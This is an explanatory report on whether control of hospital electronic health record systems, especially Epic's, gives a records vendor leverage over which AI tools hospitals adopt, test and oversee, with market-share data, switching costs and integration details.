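# Control of Records Infrastructure as a Source of Power over AI Systems

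## What is a data-integration chokepoint, and how could it give power over AI?

A data-integration chokepoint is a system that combines an institution's records and that other software must go through to read or change them. In American hospitals, the closest thing to one is the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a hospital or clinic keeps patient records and does much of its daily work. A few companies sell most of these systems, and the largest, Epic Systems, now also sells AI. A company in that position might gain influence over which AI models a hospital uses, how they are tested and who can switch them off. People in the field disagree about whether such a company does gain this power and whether it would last.

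### One hospital and its record

When a woman arrives at an emergency department with a fever and a cough, a clerk registers her, a nurse enters her temperature and blood pressure, and a doctor orders blood tests, a chest X-ray and an antibiotic. The laboratory sends back results, the pharmacy checks the antibiotic against her allergies, and after she goes home the billing office turns the visit into a claim on her insurer. All of them work in the electronic health record (EHR). The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) is the federal office that oversees health records software. Its *Electronic Health Records* lists billing data among an EHR's contents, alongside progress notes, vital signs, diagnoses, medications, radiology images and test results. In a viewpoint summarised by EHRIntelligence, the physicians Kevin Johnson and William Stead consider the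 word "record" a misnomer for this reason, and describe the EHR as infrastructure for automating a hospital's clinical and administrative work.

There are practical reasons for keeping all this in one place. The pharmacy can check the antibiotic order against the patient's allergies only if it can see both. The billing office can defend a charge only if it can see the note behind it, and American insurers base payment on detailed documentation. *A problem of Epic proportion*, a critical history of the market by Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues (2026), gives this as one reason hospitals favour systems with strong billing functions. Congress also encouraged adoption through the HITECH Act of 2009, which set aside $27 billion to reward hospitals that adopted EHRs and introduced penalties from 2015 for those that did not. The share of hospitals with a certified system rose from roughly 10% in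 2008 to 96% in 2021.

Now suppose the hospital wants software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. This is predictive AI, a model that estimates the chance of an outcome. To estimate the risk for the woman with the cough, the model needs her vital signs, laboratory values and medications, updated whenever they change. A nurse could copy the data into a separate program, but hardly any ward has the staff to do that for every patient through the night.

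The estimate must also reach somebody who can act on it. Many decision-support tools open only when a clinician launches them (The Pew Charitable Trusts, *Technology Offers Solutions to Ease Burdens on Clinicians*, 2020), so the clinician has to know that the tool exists and remember it at the right moment. A sepsis warning doesn't help the patient if nobody opens the window it appears in. The model therefore depends on the EHR both for its data and for a place on the screen where doctors and nurses already work.

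Generative AI, meaning models that produce text or other content, often depends less on the record. The best-known hospital example is the ambient scribe, which drafts the clinical note from a recording of the conversation between doctor and patient, so its main input comes from a microphone. In a national survey, hospitals bought generative tools from outside companies more often than predictive ones. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) suggests this may be because many generative tools can do without structured data from the EHR. But this independence is only partial, because somebody still has to get the scribe's note into the chart, and a model that summarises a patient's chart needs access to it.

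Records vendors, such as Epic, Oracle Health and MEDITECH, sell and maintain EHRs. An AI tool made by the records vendor is a built-in tool, and one made by any other company is a third-party tool. Some hospitals also write their own. Epic's AI Charting, a built-in tool released in February 2026, listens during the visit, drafts the note and queues up orders for the doctor, according to Axios' *Health tech startups grapple with EHRs' embrace of AI* (2026).

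A third-party tool usually connects through an application programming interface (API), a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. The standard format and API for health data is Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR). What the tool can do depends on the interface, which may let it read a laboratory result without allowing write-back, the ability to enter a note or an order. According to Heymann (2026), of the analytics firm Galen Growth, the link to Epic that OpenAI shipped in September 2026 can read the chart but lacks write-back. OpenAI did not build the link as a scribe, so a direct comparison with AI Charting would be unfair, but the gap between the two gives a good idea of how much write-back matters.

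Write-back matters most for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks in software. An agent might identify an overdue scan, order it, book the appointment and write to the patient. Epic has begun to let its own agents fetch information and perform tasks in outside applications (Landi 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). It plans to let outside agents connect to its software in 2027.

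### Rights, custody and control of access

People arguing over who "owns" health data often don't distinguish between who has legal rights over it, who holds it, and who controls the technical means of accessing it.

Patients and hospitals hold most of the legal rights to health records. Under HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, patients can demand copies of their records, and a final rule sets a 15-day deadline for providing them (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). The hospital may use the records to treat patients, run its business and get paid. The vendor has no comparable rights because it handles the records on the hospital's behalf.

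Custody means holding the data. A hospital can run the database on its own machines or pay someone else to run it, and in the second case the custodian could lock the hospital out. Vendors have had this power. HIPAA Journal describes a 2014 dispute over payment and access to records between Full Circle Health Care, a small provider in Maine, and its vendor, CompuGroup. Under *FAQ 2074*, since issued by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), a vendor that uses a "kill switch" to settle a billing dispute breaks the privacy rules, and a vendor must return the data when the contract ends, on the terms the two sides agreed.

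Even where rights and custody are settled, an AI tool works only if somebody supplies documentation, a licence, a working permission and an interface that exposes the necessary function. *Information Blocking* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines such things as "interoperability elements": hardware, software, licences, technical information, privileges or services that may be necessary to access, exchange or use electronic health information and that the party in question controls. "Use" includes the ability to understand the information and act on it. A hospital can have every legal right to its sepsis data, and keep the data on its own server, and still need the vendor's cooperation to show a third-party warning to the night nurse.

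A debate at an industry conference in November 2026 illustrates this difference. Deans (2026), in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*, reports that Seth Howard, Epic's head of research and development, said the company supplies the technology while patients and health systems decide which applications connect. "We can't be the gatekeepers of every application," he said. Brendan Keeler, who advises on data exchange at the consultancy HTD Health, said Epic's planned agent connection is "just an API" and would be limited to the functions the EHR makes accessible. Both can be correct, because Howard was talking about who has the right to choose an application and Keeler about what the chosen application can then do.

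US law reaches the technical layer through its ban on information blocking, which is a practice likely to interfere with access to, exchange of, or use of electronic health information, unless an exception applies. ONC's *Information Blocking Bootcamp 201* (2025) includes the office's December 2025 guidance that hindering access by automated tools, including agentic AI, could fall under the ban. The protection this gives a third-party developer depends on the exceptions and on enforcement.

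### Three kinds of leverage

Leverage here means the ability to change what others do with AI by granting, pricing, delaying or refusing something they need. The claim is that control of the record gives a vendor leverage over three things, and the evidence for each is different.

A records vendor could influence which AI models a hospital uses. It could refuse to provide an interface or take a year to provide one. It could also use price. According to *Damn it, they're good*, an essay by Wachter, the chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, Epic has offered some customers a bundle of AI tools for a single price, undercutting many start-ups. (Wachter advises three companies that may compete with Epic, and uses Epic as a doctor.) He also quotes an administrator whose health system would choose a B-grade Epic tool over an A-minus tool from a third party.

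A hospital may prefer the built-in tool because it is easy to turn on and because the hospital is confident that Epic will still exist in five years. These reasons give the vendor an advantage, but the vendor does not have leverage unless it can make the alternative worse than it has to be, for instance by keeping for itself a connection that it could offer to others at little cost. Market shares alone are not enough to distinguish leverage from this kind of advantage.

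Another is local evaluation, in which a hospital tests a model on its own data. Careful hospitals do this because a model that performs well in a developer's tests may do badly on a different hospital's patients. They need the model's predictions, the patients' later outcomes and some way to join the two, and much of this is in the EHR. SMART Health IT's *Comments on FDA Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describe a FHIR interface for extracting records in bulk, which an institution could use to retrieve the records of every patient a device had been used for. The comments add that the capability is uneven in practice. Vendors do not fully control evaluation, however. University of Michigan researchers found that false alarms vastly outnumbered true ones in the sepsis model Epic released in 2017, and they were able to publish the result despite Epic's market position.

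The remaining kind is leverage over oversight, meaning who can watch, change or stop a running model. With a built-in tool, the vendor designs the activity log, the settings and the off switch. With a third-party tool, the vendor does not run the model, but it can narrow or cut the connection the model depends on, either on purpose or through a careless update. Oversight matters more with agents, because an unsupervised agent can enter a wrong order as well as suggest one. Epic has announced Agent Factory, a platform on which customers can build, customise and monitor agents. A hospital that adopts it would monitor its AI through the records vendor's software. That might well improve supervision, because staff would have a single place to look, but they would have only the view that the vendor chose to build.

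### Five conditions

The claim depends on five conditions, each a matter of degree. A company does not meet them all just by selling EHRs.

A chokepoint requires that there be few suppliers. Any one hospital usually relies on one main EHR, so in a sense every vendor has a monopoly over its own customers. The number of vendors still matters when a hospital is buying a system, because it could pick one with more open interfaces. It also matters to AI developers, who can ignore a hostile vendor with 3% of the market but not one with close to half.

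A chokepoint also requires that there be no good way around it. Software can operate the EHR by reading the screen and clicking as a person would, and Keeler argues that this sometimes reaches more of a clinician's workflow than the API does. Howard replied that direct connections are faster and cheaper to run. If so, the size of that advantage roughly limits the vendor's power, because customers will tolerate fees and delays only until operating the EHR through the screen becomes the better option. Better screen-operating agents would lower that limit, unless the vendor can block them.

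A data-integration chokepoint gives a vendor power only if leaving is costly. A hospital that could easily change its EHR would have little to fear from the vendor. Abulibdeh and colleagues put the cost of leaving Epic at hundreds of millions of dollars for a large health system, and sometimes more than a billion.

The vendor must be able to treat tools differently. If it gave every developer the same interfaces, prices and technical help that its own AI teams receive, it would still sit at a chokepoint but could not use it to favour some tools over others. A vendor can discriminate without refusing access outright. Kannarkat, Abraham and King (2026) call it "workflow blocking" when a tool can technically exchange data with the EHR but is constrained in how it functions in practice. A vendor can also give one developer special treatment. In 2023 Epic made the scribe company Abridge the first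 member of a partner programme, which gave Abridge immediate access to over a third of US hospitals, according to TechTarget's *Epic controls 42% of the US EHR market*. Rival scribe companies told Wachter that the partnership's technical benefit was mostly marketing.

The vendor must also have a motive to shut rivals out. A company that sold only records software would normally welcome good third-party AI, because it makes the company's own product more useful. That incentive changes once the company sells competing AI. Epic, for example, invested in the AI scribe company Abridge, then announced its own scribe in 2025. The motive need not be hostile. Epic's founder, Judy Faulkner, has long held that a product works reliably only if its maker has complete control over the components, and a hospital that has spent years combining software from many suppliers may agree. It is harder to say whether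 shutting rivals out, which economists call foreclosure, would be profitable, since it would also make the vendor's records software less attractive to customers.

Epic is the main case because it comes nearest to meeting all five conditions. It holds 43.7% of the EHR market in acute care hospitals, which treat short-term illness and injury, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The AI boom could boost Epic's position, health system execs say*. It has released more than 100 AI tools by Wachter's count. It has also drawn the most legal attention. Texas sued in December 2025, alleging a monopoly (Landi, 2025, *Texas AG's lawsuit alleges Epic monopolizes EHR market*), and two sources told Reuters in August 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission was conducting an antitrust investigation (Godoy, 2026, *Exclusive-FTC probes health records giant Epic Systems, sources say*). Neither the lawsuit nor the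 reported investigation is a finding of wrongdoing. Epic's defenders make the serious argument that no law requires a hospital to buy Epic, and that sophisticated hospitals keep choosing it after long comparisons.

Testing the claim on the largest vendor also favours the claim. If Epic cannot steer how hospitals use AI, MEDITECH almost certainly cannot. But if Epic can, that is much weaker evidence that other records companies can, because Epic's strength owes a good deal to American billing rules, hospital mergers and the subsidies of 2009. A records company in another country or industry may have benefited from none of these.

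## How concentrated is the market for hospital records systems, and why do hospitals rarely switch?

Two of the conditions for a chokepoint are few suppliers and high switching costs, and both can be checked against market data and studies of what hospitals have done.

### Market shares

The most widely quoted market shares come from KLAS Research, which tracks hospital software contracts using public information, conversations with health care organisations and vendors' lists of new customers. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*, KLAS put Epic at 43.7% of US acute care hospitals in 2025, Oracle Health at 21.9% and MEDITECH at 14.7%. TruBridge had 7.6%, Altera Digital Health 2.9%, and all other companies 9.2%. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic sees biggest year for hospital EHR growth* gives the 2024 shares by beds as well as by hospitals.

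| Vendor | Hospitals, 2024 | Hospitals, 2025 | Beds, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic | 42.3% | 43.7% | 54.9% |
| Oracle Health | 22.9% | 21.9% | 22.1% |
| MEDITECH | 14.8% | 14.7% | 12.7% |

Epic has a higher share of beds than of hospitals because its hospitals are larger. In 2025 it had 56.9% of beds, which means that the average hospital on Epic had about 1.7 times as many beds as the average hospital on another system. Epic already led among the largest hospitals by 2019, when Healthcare Dive reported that 163 of them used Epic, 77 used Cerner (which Oracle bought in 2022), 16 used Allscripts and 12 used MEDITECH. Beds are probably the better measure for a company that wants its AI to reach patients. *Vendor of choice and the effectiveness of policies* (Castillo, Sirbu and Davis, 2018) similarly weighted hospitals by beds as a proxy for the number of patients.

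The shares also depend on which hospitals one counts. An undated list from the data company Definitive Healthcare puts Epic at 37.7%, Oracle at 21.7% and MEDITECH at 13.2%. It includes VistA, the system the Veterans Health Administration developed for its own hospitals, so it probably covers a broader set of hospitals than KLAS.

### The concentration index

Economists and competition authorities summarise shares like these with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in a market. It reaches 10,000 when one firm has everything. Squaring gives large firms much more weight than small ones. For KLAS's 2025 hospital shares, the three largest vendors contribute

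43.7² + 21.9² + 14.7² = 1,910 + 480 + 216 ≈ 2,605.

TruBridge and Altera bring the total to about 2,672. The remaining 9.2% could add at most 85 points, if one company held all of it, so the true figure is between 2,672 and 2,756. The 2024 bed shares give a much higher total of about 3,664 from the three largest vendors, including 3,014 from Epic.

US authorities call a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. This threshold comes from the 2023 merger guidelines, which the second Trump administration kept, according to The Global Legal Post. Under the 2010 guidelines it was 2,500 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The market scores a little above 2,500 when the index is calculated from KLAS's hospital shares, and far above it when calculated from KLAS's bed shares. Definitive Healthcare's broader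 list gives only about 2,155. The market is therefore highly concentrated by the current standard on all three measures, but by the 2010 standard only on KLAS's data.

The authorities use these thresholds to judge mergers. In a highly concentrated market, they presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points. If Epic bought a rival with 1.2% of hospitals, the index would rise by about 105 points (twice the product of the two shares), enough to trigger the presumption. But Epic gained 1.4 percentage points in 2025 by winning contracts, and the presumption does not apply to growth of that kind.

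The HHI also leaves out most of what matters for leverage. It doesn't measure how often customers switch, so a market where a third of them change supplier every year can have the same HHI as one where nobody ever does. It also measures installed systems, which can lag well behind current purchases. Epic won nearly 70% of the hospitals that made a purchase decision in 2024, far more than its share of existing hospitals.

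The market for clinic records systems is somewhat different. Mandeville, Rahman and Gardner (2020) studied Rhode Island from 2009 to 2017 and found that the market among outpatient physicians stayed competitive, while the inpatient market became highly concentrated in 2015. More recent national data make the difference look smaller, at least for Epic. *EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians* (Everson, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that 42% of 8,122 surveyed family physicians used Epic as their main system, a share that alone contributes 1,764 points to an HHI. A likely reason is that hospitals own many clinics, since 35% of the physicians worked mainly at a site owned by a hospital or health system. The rest of the market is more fragmented, with 19% of physicians using systems that the survey did not list or that fewer than 100 respondents used.

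### How the market consolidated

Abulibdeh and colleagues, citing a 2023 study by Holmgren and Apathy, report that the HHI for hospital records systems rose from 1,452 in 2012 to over 2,500 in 2018. They describe the 2012 market as competitive, though it would count as moderately concentrated under today's guidelines. Over the same period, Epic's share of beds rose from 20.6% to 46.5%, and Epic and Cerner together came to hold more than 70%. The HHI was probably calculated by beds too, since the shares reported with it are. If so, the comparable recent figure is 3,664, and concentration has risen well above its 2018 level.

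Subsidies under the HITECH Act started the rush to install records systems. By 2015, 83.8% of nonfederal hospitals had one, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. A hospital that has to install a system quickly will favour a vendor that has done it before at scale, such as Epic, which won a $1.8 billion contract in 2003 with Kaiser Permanente, a health system with 8.4 million patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that the government's certification tests were too easy, so weaker vendors sold systems that could not meet later requirements, and hospitals then moved to stronger vendors.

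The subsidies can't be the whole explanation, however, because Epic's share of beds rose another eight percentage points between 2018 and 2024, when nearly every hospital already had a system. That growth came from hospitals switching vendors, which mergers often prompted them to do.

Hospital systems that merge move to a shared record less reliably than people assume, despite the obvious case for doing so. Healthcare Innovation's *Is the Link Between Hospital Mergers and EHR Consolidation Overstated?* (2019) describes an analysis of 88 hospitals that changed hands between 2012 and 2014. Eighteen already used the buyer's main vendor and 31 switched to it by 2016, but 39 stayed on something else. This probably understates the eventual effect, since switching often took two years and the hospitals acquired in 2014 had only that long. Hospital ownership was concentrated by 2024, when one or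 two health systems controlled all inpatient care in nearly half of US metropolitan areas, according to Godwin, Levinson and Neuman (2026), in *One or Two Health Systems Controlled the Entire Market*.

### How often hospitals switch

*Costs of Technological Frictions* (Dix, Moran and Nguyen, 2026) found that about 8% of hospitals changed vendor each year between 2005 and 2019. Switching is therefore not especially rare overall, but it is uneven. If every hospital had had the same 8% chance each year, about 63% would have switched at least once between 2005 and 2017, but only 43% did. Some hospitals switched repeatedly, and more than half never switched in that period.

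Switching has recently become less common. KLAS Research's *Uncertainty on Multiple Fronts Slowed EHR Purchases* reports that 164 hospitals made a purchase decision in 2025, down from 272 in 2024. Epic's net gain of 77 hospitals raised its market share by 1.4 points, which implies a market of very roughly 5,500 hospitals, so about 3% made a decision. The share that switched vendors is smaller, because KLAS also counts upgrades to a newer product from the same vendor. Of the 44 customers on MEDITECH's older systems that made a decision, 84% stayed with MEDITECH.

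The fall has causes besides lock-in. *US Acute Care EHR Market Share 2026* (Tate and Warburton, 2026) attributes it to uncertainty about government policy, to Oracle Health customers waiting to see what becomes of the company's new product, and to health systems spending on AI and other tools with quicker returns. A hospital that buys AI instead of a new records system is adding to what it runs on the old one.

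Switching heavily favors Epic. In 2025 Epic lost one customer. Oracle Health lost a net 56 hospitals, most heavily among small health systems, and nearly all of those went to Epic. In KLAS's sample of Oracle Health customers, 30% said the company was not part of their long-term plans, and another 35% said either that they might leave or that they "want to leave but can't". The 35% figure is about the most direct evidence of lock-in available, though KLAS combines the two answers. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for Epic's customers, most of whom may not want to leave.

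### What makes leaving costly

The cost of a migration includes licences, consultants, data conversion, the redesign of daily work and lost productivity while staff learn the new system. Partners HealthCare, now Mass General Brigham, budgeted $600 million for its move to Epic and spent $1.2 billion. Abulibdeh and colleagues mistakenly cite this as an example of how expensive it is to leave Epic, but it is still good evidence that big migrations are expensive. Hospitals leaving Oracle Health face the same kinds of costs and move anyway. Migration costs can explain why hospitals seldom switch, but not why nearly all of those that do switch go in the same direction.

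Staff training favours Epic more clearly. Around 60% of US teaching hospitals run Epic, and more than 90% of medical students and residents train on it, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues. The second figure can be higher because trainees rotate through several hospitals. Most new doctors therefore already know Epic, and a hospital that chose another system would have to teach them to use it. Hospitals also need Epic-certified staff to configure the software. These staff are scarce, which critics attribute partly to Epic's noncompete terms. How much this affects purchasing is unclear, because nobody has measured how many hospitals would choose differently if their doctors had trained on another system.

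Bundling makes switching records systems a larger job. Hospitals commonly use Epic's patient portal, billing and analytics along with its records system, so switching means replacing them all at once or paying to connect the old modules to the new system. But customers often want the bundle. KLAS found that MEDITECH's customers were asking for broader capabilities so that they could drop third-party products. A bundle that is convenient at first can later discourage a hospital from switching. Each built-in AI tool a hospital adopts adds to the bundle.

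The remaining cause, better exchange of records between hospitals on the same vendor's system, has the strongest evidence, although the most quoted figures are not the best ones. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite interoperability scores of 0.68 for sites that share a vendor and 0.22 for sites that don't. The scores come from *Quantitating and assessing interoperability between electronic health records* (Bernstam, Warner and colleagues, 2022), which covered 68 cancer-care sites on five vendors' systems. For six drugs and six laboratory tests, the study estimated how likely it was that two sites used the same text to identify an item. A score of 0.68 therefore means that the receiving site would recognize about two thirds of the items. Without weighting for the number of sites on each system, the scores were 0.57 and 0.20.

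The study measured agreement on codes for twelve items in one specialty and did not test whether records actually arrive. Jercich's *Even using the same EHR vendor doesn't guarantee interoperability* reports that the researchers kept the vendors anonymous, so the scores are not evidence about Epic in particular. They do support the general claim that sharing a vendor helps, as do doctors' reports. ONC's *Raising the Bar on Interoperability* found that 38% of family physicians could easily use outside information from the same vendor's system, compared with 8% for a different vendor's.

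Patient outcomes provide better evidence. An earlier version of the study of switching, by Dix, Moran and Nguyen (2024), used Medicare claims from 2005 to 2019 to follow pairs of hospitals that send each other patients. It compared outcomes before and after one hospital switched to the other's vendor. Charges for patients transferred between the two hospitals fell by 4%, and hospital admissions within 60 days fell by 11% for referred patients. Transfers between the hospitals rose by 8% and referrals by 9-10%. Changes of vendor that did not put a pair on the same system had no such effect, which makes it less likely that something else happening when hospitals changed systems caused the results.

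A hospital surrounded by Epic hospitals can lose patients, and their revenue, by running something else. Of the major vendors, Epic had the best record exchange among its own customers and the widest gap between that and its exchange with hospitals using other systems. Between 2013 and 2019, most of the benefits of switching to Epic went to hospitals in areas where it was already common. Buyers seem to understand this. Hospitals choosing Epic in 2025 frequently mentioned easier exchange with regional partners, according to TechTarget's *Health systems delay EHR purchases amid uncertainty, rising AI investment*.

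Unlike the other causes, this one benefits patients. Dix and colleagues simulated a country in which every hospital used Epic and found that it would achieve 61% of the benefit of perfect exchange between all systems. Their model leaves out the effects a monopoly might have on prices or innovation. Their results suggest that good exchange across vendors would bring a larger benefit. Such exchange, which federal data-sharing law is meant to bring about, would weaken Epic's pull on other vendors' customers.

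### Did Epic win because it is better?

Epic's defenders think hospitals' preference for Epic explains its position better than lock-in does. Epic installs its systems with its own staff, where competitors rely heavily on consultants, and it has a reputation for finishing installations, which matters to a hospital board about to spend several hundred million dollars. KLAS, which sells its reports to vendors as well as to hospitals, has consistently ranked Epic near the top, and Health Data Management's *Unpacking the dynamics of the hospital EMR market* describes loyal customers who recommend it to their peers. Oracle Health's main system was the lowest-scoring ranked product in KLAS's 2026 ratings. Many hospitals that choose Epic after long comparisons have years of experience with a competitor.

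This is a good argument, and it explains the one-way switching better than migration costs do, but it has two weaknesses. First, record exchange works better between hospitals that use the same vendor, so each hospital's choice depends partly on what its neighbours have already chosen. Even a free and careful choice therefore doesn't reflect only the quality of the software. Second, different measures of quality give different results. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* used a test of whether hospital systems flag dangerous drug orders. From 2017 to 2019, the average scores for four unnamed vendors ranged only from 62.6% to 65.9%, while individual hospitals using a single vendor's system ranged from below 24% to 100%. On this one safety function, how a hospital sets up its system seems to matter far more than which vendor supplies it.

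Epic's record in northern Europe is another test, because it had neither American billing rules nor a dense network of existing customers to help it there. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe a bad start in each of three countries. In Norway, clinicians protested against the 3.7 billion kroner Helseplattformen project, and health authorities warned that it endangered patients. In Denmark, mistranslated prompts slowed routine tasks, and nearly a third of physicians were still deeply dissatisfied years after the launch. In Finland, fewer than 10% of clinicians agreed that the €408 million Apotti system had improved the quality of care.

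Abulibdeh and colleagues conclude that Epic's American success reflects market structure rather than clear technical superiority. The Nordic cases don't quite show that, because Norway was reorganising work across several hospitals at the same time and the software needed translating and adapting in every country. There is also no comparison with a rival doing the same job. The closest is in *KLAS Releases Global Hospital EHR Market Share 2026 Report* (Pennic, 2026), which describes a Swedish region that spent seven years preparing Oracle's system, went live, and then cancelled it. The Nordic cases do show that Epic's software doesn't succeed everywhere, but it may still be the best product for American hospitals, since it was built for them.

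Epic may have won its customers on merit, but its leverage over their AI depends on whether they could leave if it began to treat them worse. Leaving would cost a hospital that chose Epic for good reasons in 2015 as much as one that chose it for bad reasons.

The market is much more divided outside the United States. Local and regional vendors won 66% of the 447 hospitals in KLAS's 2025 count of new contracts abroad, Pennic reports. Epic won 34 hospitals, about 8%, through seven contracts. Hospitals abroad also tend to choose systems their neighbours use. All but one of Epic's seven contracts used Community Connect, an arrangement in which a hospital joins the Epic system of a larger institution nearby. In Ontario, nine hospitals used it to replace MEDITECH together.

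## How does an AI tool reach a hospital's records, and what can the records vendor control on the way?

If hospitals rarely leave their records vendor, the vendor's leverage over AI depends largely on what it controls between the database and the clinicians. Suppose a start-up wants to sell a sepsis-prediction model to a hospital that uses Epic's records system. Epic has its own sepsis model, so the hospital can choose between them.

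### Winning the contract

Epic can affect the start-up's chances before the start-up's tool is connected to a hospital's records. It typically announces AI tools at its summer user meeting, 6 to 12 months before they are ready, and Wachter thinks this leads much of the market to put off buying. Epic's own scribe, for example, came out six months after it was announced, so a hospital that had not yet bought a scribe had a good reason to wait. Early announcements also help hospitals, which plan budgets far ahead and want to know what their main supplier is building. Wachter relies on what executives have told him, which doesn't show how many purchases the announcements delayed.

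Epic's single-price bundle can cover its entire AI portfolio, according to Wachter in *Platforms*. A hospital that has bought the bundle can add another Epic tool at no extra cost, which makes it harder for a start-up to compete on price.

The hospital still chooses which AI tool to use. Epic's *API Subscription Agreement*, the contract under which hospitals use Epic's public interfaces, makes the hospital responsible for vetting each outside developer and for checking that the product is accurate, complete and appropriate.

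### Registration and testing

The start-up registers its product on open.epic, Epic's free site for developers, and lists every API the product will use. Epic issues a client ID, which identifies the application to a hospital's system and determines how much data it may see. Each customer runs its own copy of Epic's software, so there is no central server to connect to. The hospital asks for the client ID to be delivered to its copy, the start-up switches on the keys for that hospital, and the two sides install and test the product. According to Epic's *Developer Resources*, this can all be done without the company's involvement.

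*Epic Integration Cost and Timeline (2026)*, by Medblocks, a company that sells training to developers, describes a slower process than Epic does. According to Medblocks, the start-up signs an agreement with Epic, the hospital signs its own API agreement, the start-up and the hospital sign a privacy contract, and a member of the hospital's staff loads the product. This takes weeks at best and often months, and the start-up repeats most of it at the next hospital. Medblocks puts the engineering cost of a serious tool for clinicians at $25,000 to $100,000. The two accounts are compatible because Epic describes the minimum and Medblocks describes a typical clinical product.

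Most of that delay is on the hospital's side, which weakens the claim that Epic uses it as a weapon. But Epic can remove steps when it wants to. It automatically delivers the client IDs of qualifying patient apps to American hospitals, so their developers don't have to wait for each hospital. It doesn't do this for clinical tools, for the good reason that a hospital should decide what software advises its nurses.

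Testing starts in a free sandbox, a practice system filled with invented patients. The start-up can check there that its software retrieves a blood test correctly, but it can't find out whether the predictions are good. It can also join Vendor Services, an optional programme that costs $1,900 a year. Epic's *Developer Support* lists what members get, including non-public interfaces and access to Epic's technical staff, who bill by the hour.

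If the start-up can't find an interface for what it needs, it can send Epic a form and expect an answer in 5 to 10 business days, according to Epic's *Showing Up in Showroom*. The wait is short, but Epic advises developers to describe their end goal, and Epic may be building the same thing. Under Epic's terms of use from October 2025, developers own what they build, but Epic may freely use any improvement they suggest to its materials. A federal reporting rule also requires Epic to collect the name, purpose and intended users of each connected application, and whether anyone actively uses it. Deans reports that some developers still worry about the intellectual property wording in Epic's support agreement, although Epic has made changes to the programme.

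Epic's own sepsis model needs no client ID and no contract with a new supplier. The hospital still has to decide whether to turn it on, which patients it should cover, and what level of risk should trigger an alert.

### Reading the data

Standard FHIR interfaces provide much of the data a sepsis model needs. To be certified, a records system must let authorised software read the data on a federal list, the United States Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI), which includes diagnoses, medications, laboratory results, vital signs and clinical notes. In slides for developers, Epic says it offers more than 500 FHIR APIs, five times as many as required, along with more than 180 interfaces based on other standards and more than 150 public APIs of its own design. A start-up could probably build a decent sepsis predictor with these interfaces alone, but it would run into several limits.

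Nurses record much of what they observe in flowsheets, grids with a row for each measurement and a column for each time. The vital signs in them are on the federal list, but many other rows are not, including hourly urine output, which falls when sepsis damages the kidneys. Epic has a separate interface for flowsheet and device data. It also warns developers to expect differences between hospitals in workflows and in which data elements they can map, so the start-up has to work out what each row means at each hospital.

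Timing is another limit. An ordinary FHIR request returns the data as they stand at that moment, so a tool that relies on these requests has to keep sending new ones to catch changes. The alternatives are event notifications and the older messaging standard HL7, which hospitals use to send out each new result or admission as it happens. Epic supports both, but the hospital's staff have to set up the feed and route it to the start-up.

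To train its model or test it on past patients, the start-up needs years of records in bulk. Epic supports bulk FHIR, but its reporting database, Clarity, holds far more data. Since September 2025 developers have been able to license Clarity's data model, which Epic (2025) presents as support for AI and analytics that need data on whole populations. According to Medblocks, developers usually arrange data extraction with the hospital, with no charge per query from Epic. However, queries to Caboodle, Epic's other reporting database, can cost up to about $4 each, with a minimum of $500 per application, per customer, per quarter. A start-up with one application and 100 customers would therefore pay at least $200,000 a year.

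The federal list also leaves out the audit log, which records who opened which chart and when. A start-up that wants to know whether a nurse opened the chart after a warning has to get that information from the hospital or rely on its own software's logs.

Some functions exist only as private APIs, which Epic doesn't offer on its free site. Medblocks puts the price at between a fraction of a cent and a little over a dollar per call. If the start-up scored 400 inpatients every hour around the clock, using three calls per score, it would make 28,800 calls a day, or about 10.5 million a year. At a tenth of a cent per call it would pay about $10,500 a year for this one hospital, at one cent about $105,000, and at one dollar more than $10 million. Nobody would pay that much, so at the highest price the start-up would score patients less often or drop the data it could get only through the expensive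 call, and its predictions might get worse.

A vendor could therefore hold back a rival by offering a useful function only in its private catalogue. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Epic does this. Epic's *Conference Summary* from 2025 lists more than 110 proprietary and bulk-data APIs beside more than 800 public ones. These counts do little to settle the question, because one missing function can matter more than a hundred available ones. Epic has also been widening access. Developers can now browse the private APIs in a self-service catalogue, and between September 2025 and April 2026 Epic released more than 50 APIs for communication between hospitals and insurers, according to Epic (2026). More than 3,700 applications now connect to its software.

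Built-in tools avoid most of these limits. Ergo Visit, which Epic launched in August 2026, compiles and summarises information from the EHR and other sources and guides the clinician through an outpatient visit. Hughes (2026), in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*, reports that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to use it. An outside company could build something similar, but would have to gather the same information through the interfaces, hospital by hospital.

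### Getting onto the screen

There are two standard ways for the start-up's warning to appear where the nurse already works.

One way is SMART on FHIR, a standard for launching outside applications from within the EHR. The nurse clicks a link in the patient's chart. The EHR opens the start-up's web page and passes it a short code, which the page exchanges for an access token. The token identifies the nurse and the patient and limits the page to the data the hospital has approved. The nurse has to click the link each time, but doesn't need to log in again or search for the patient.

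The other is CDS Hooks (CDS stands for clinical decision support). At certain moments, such as when a doctor opens a chart or is about to sign an order, the EHR sends a request to the start-up's server. The server returns a "card", a small panel with a warning, a link or a suggested order. This works well for catching a dangerous prescription, because the doctor is at the screen, but less well for sepsis, because a patient can get worse overnight when nobody has the chart open, so no request is sent.

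For that patient, the start-up can message the nurse's phone, outside the EHR. Or it can write its risk score into the record, where the hospital can set up its own alert for high scores. The second option keeps everything in one place, but it requires write-back.

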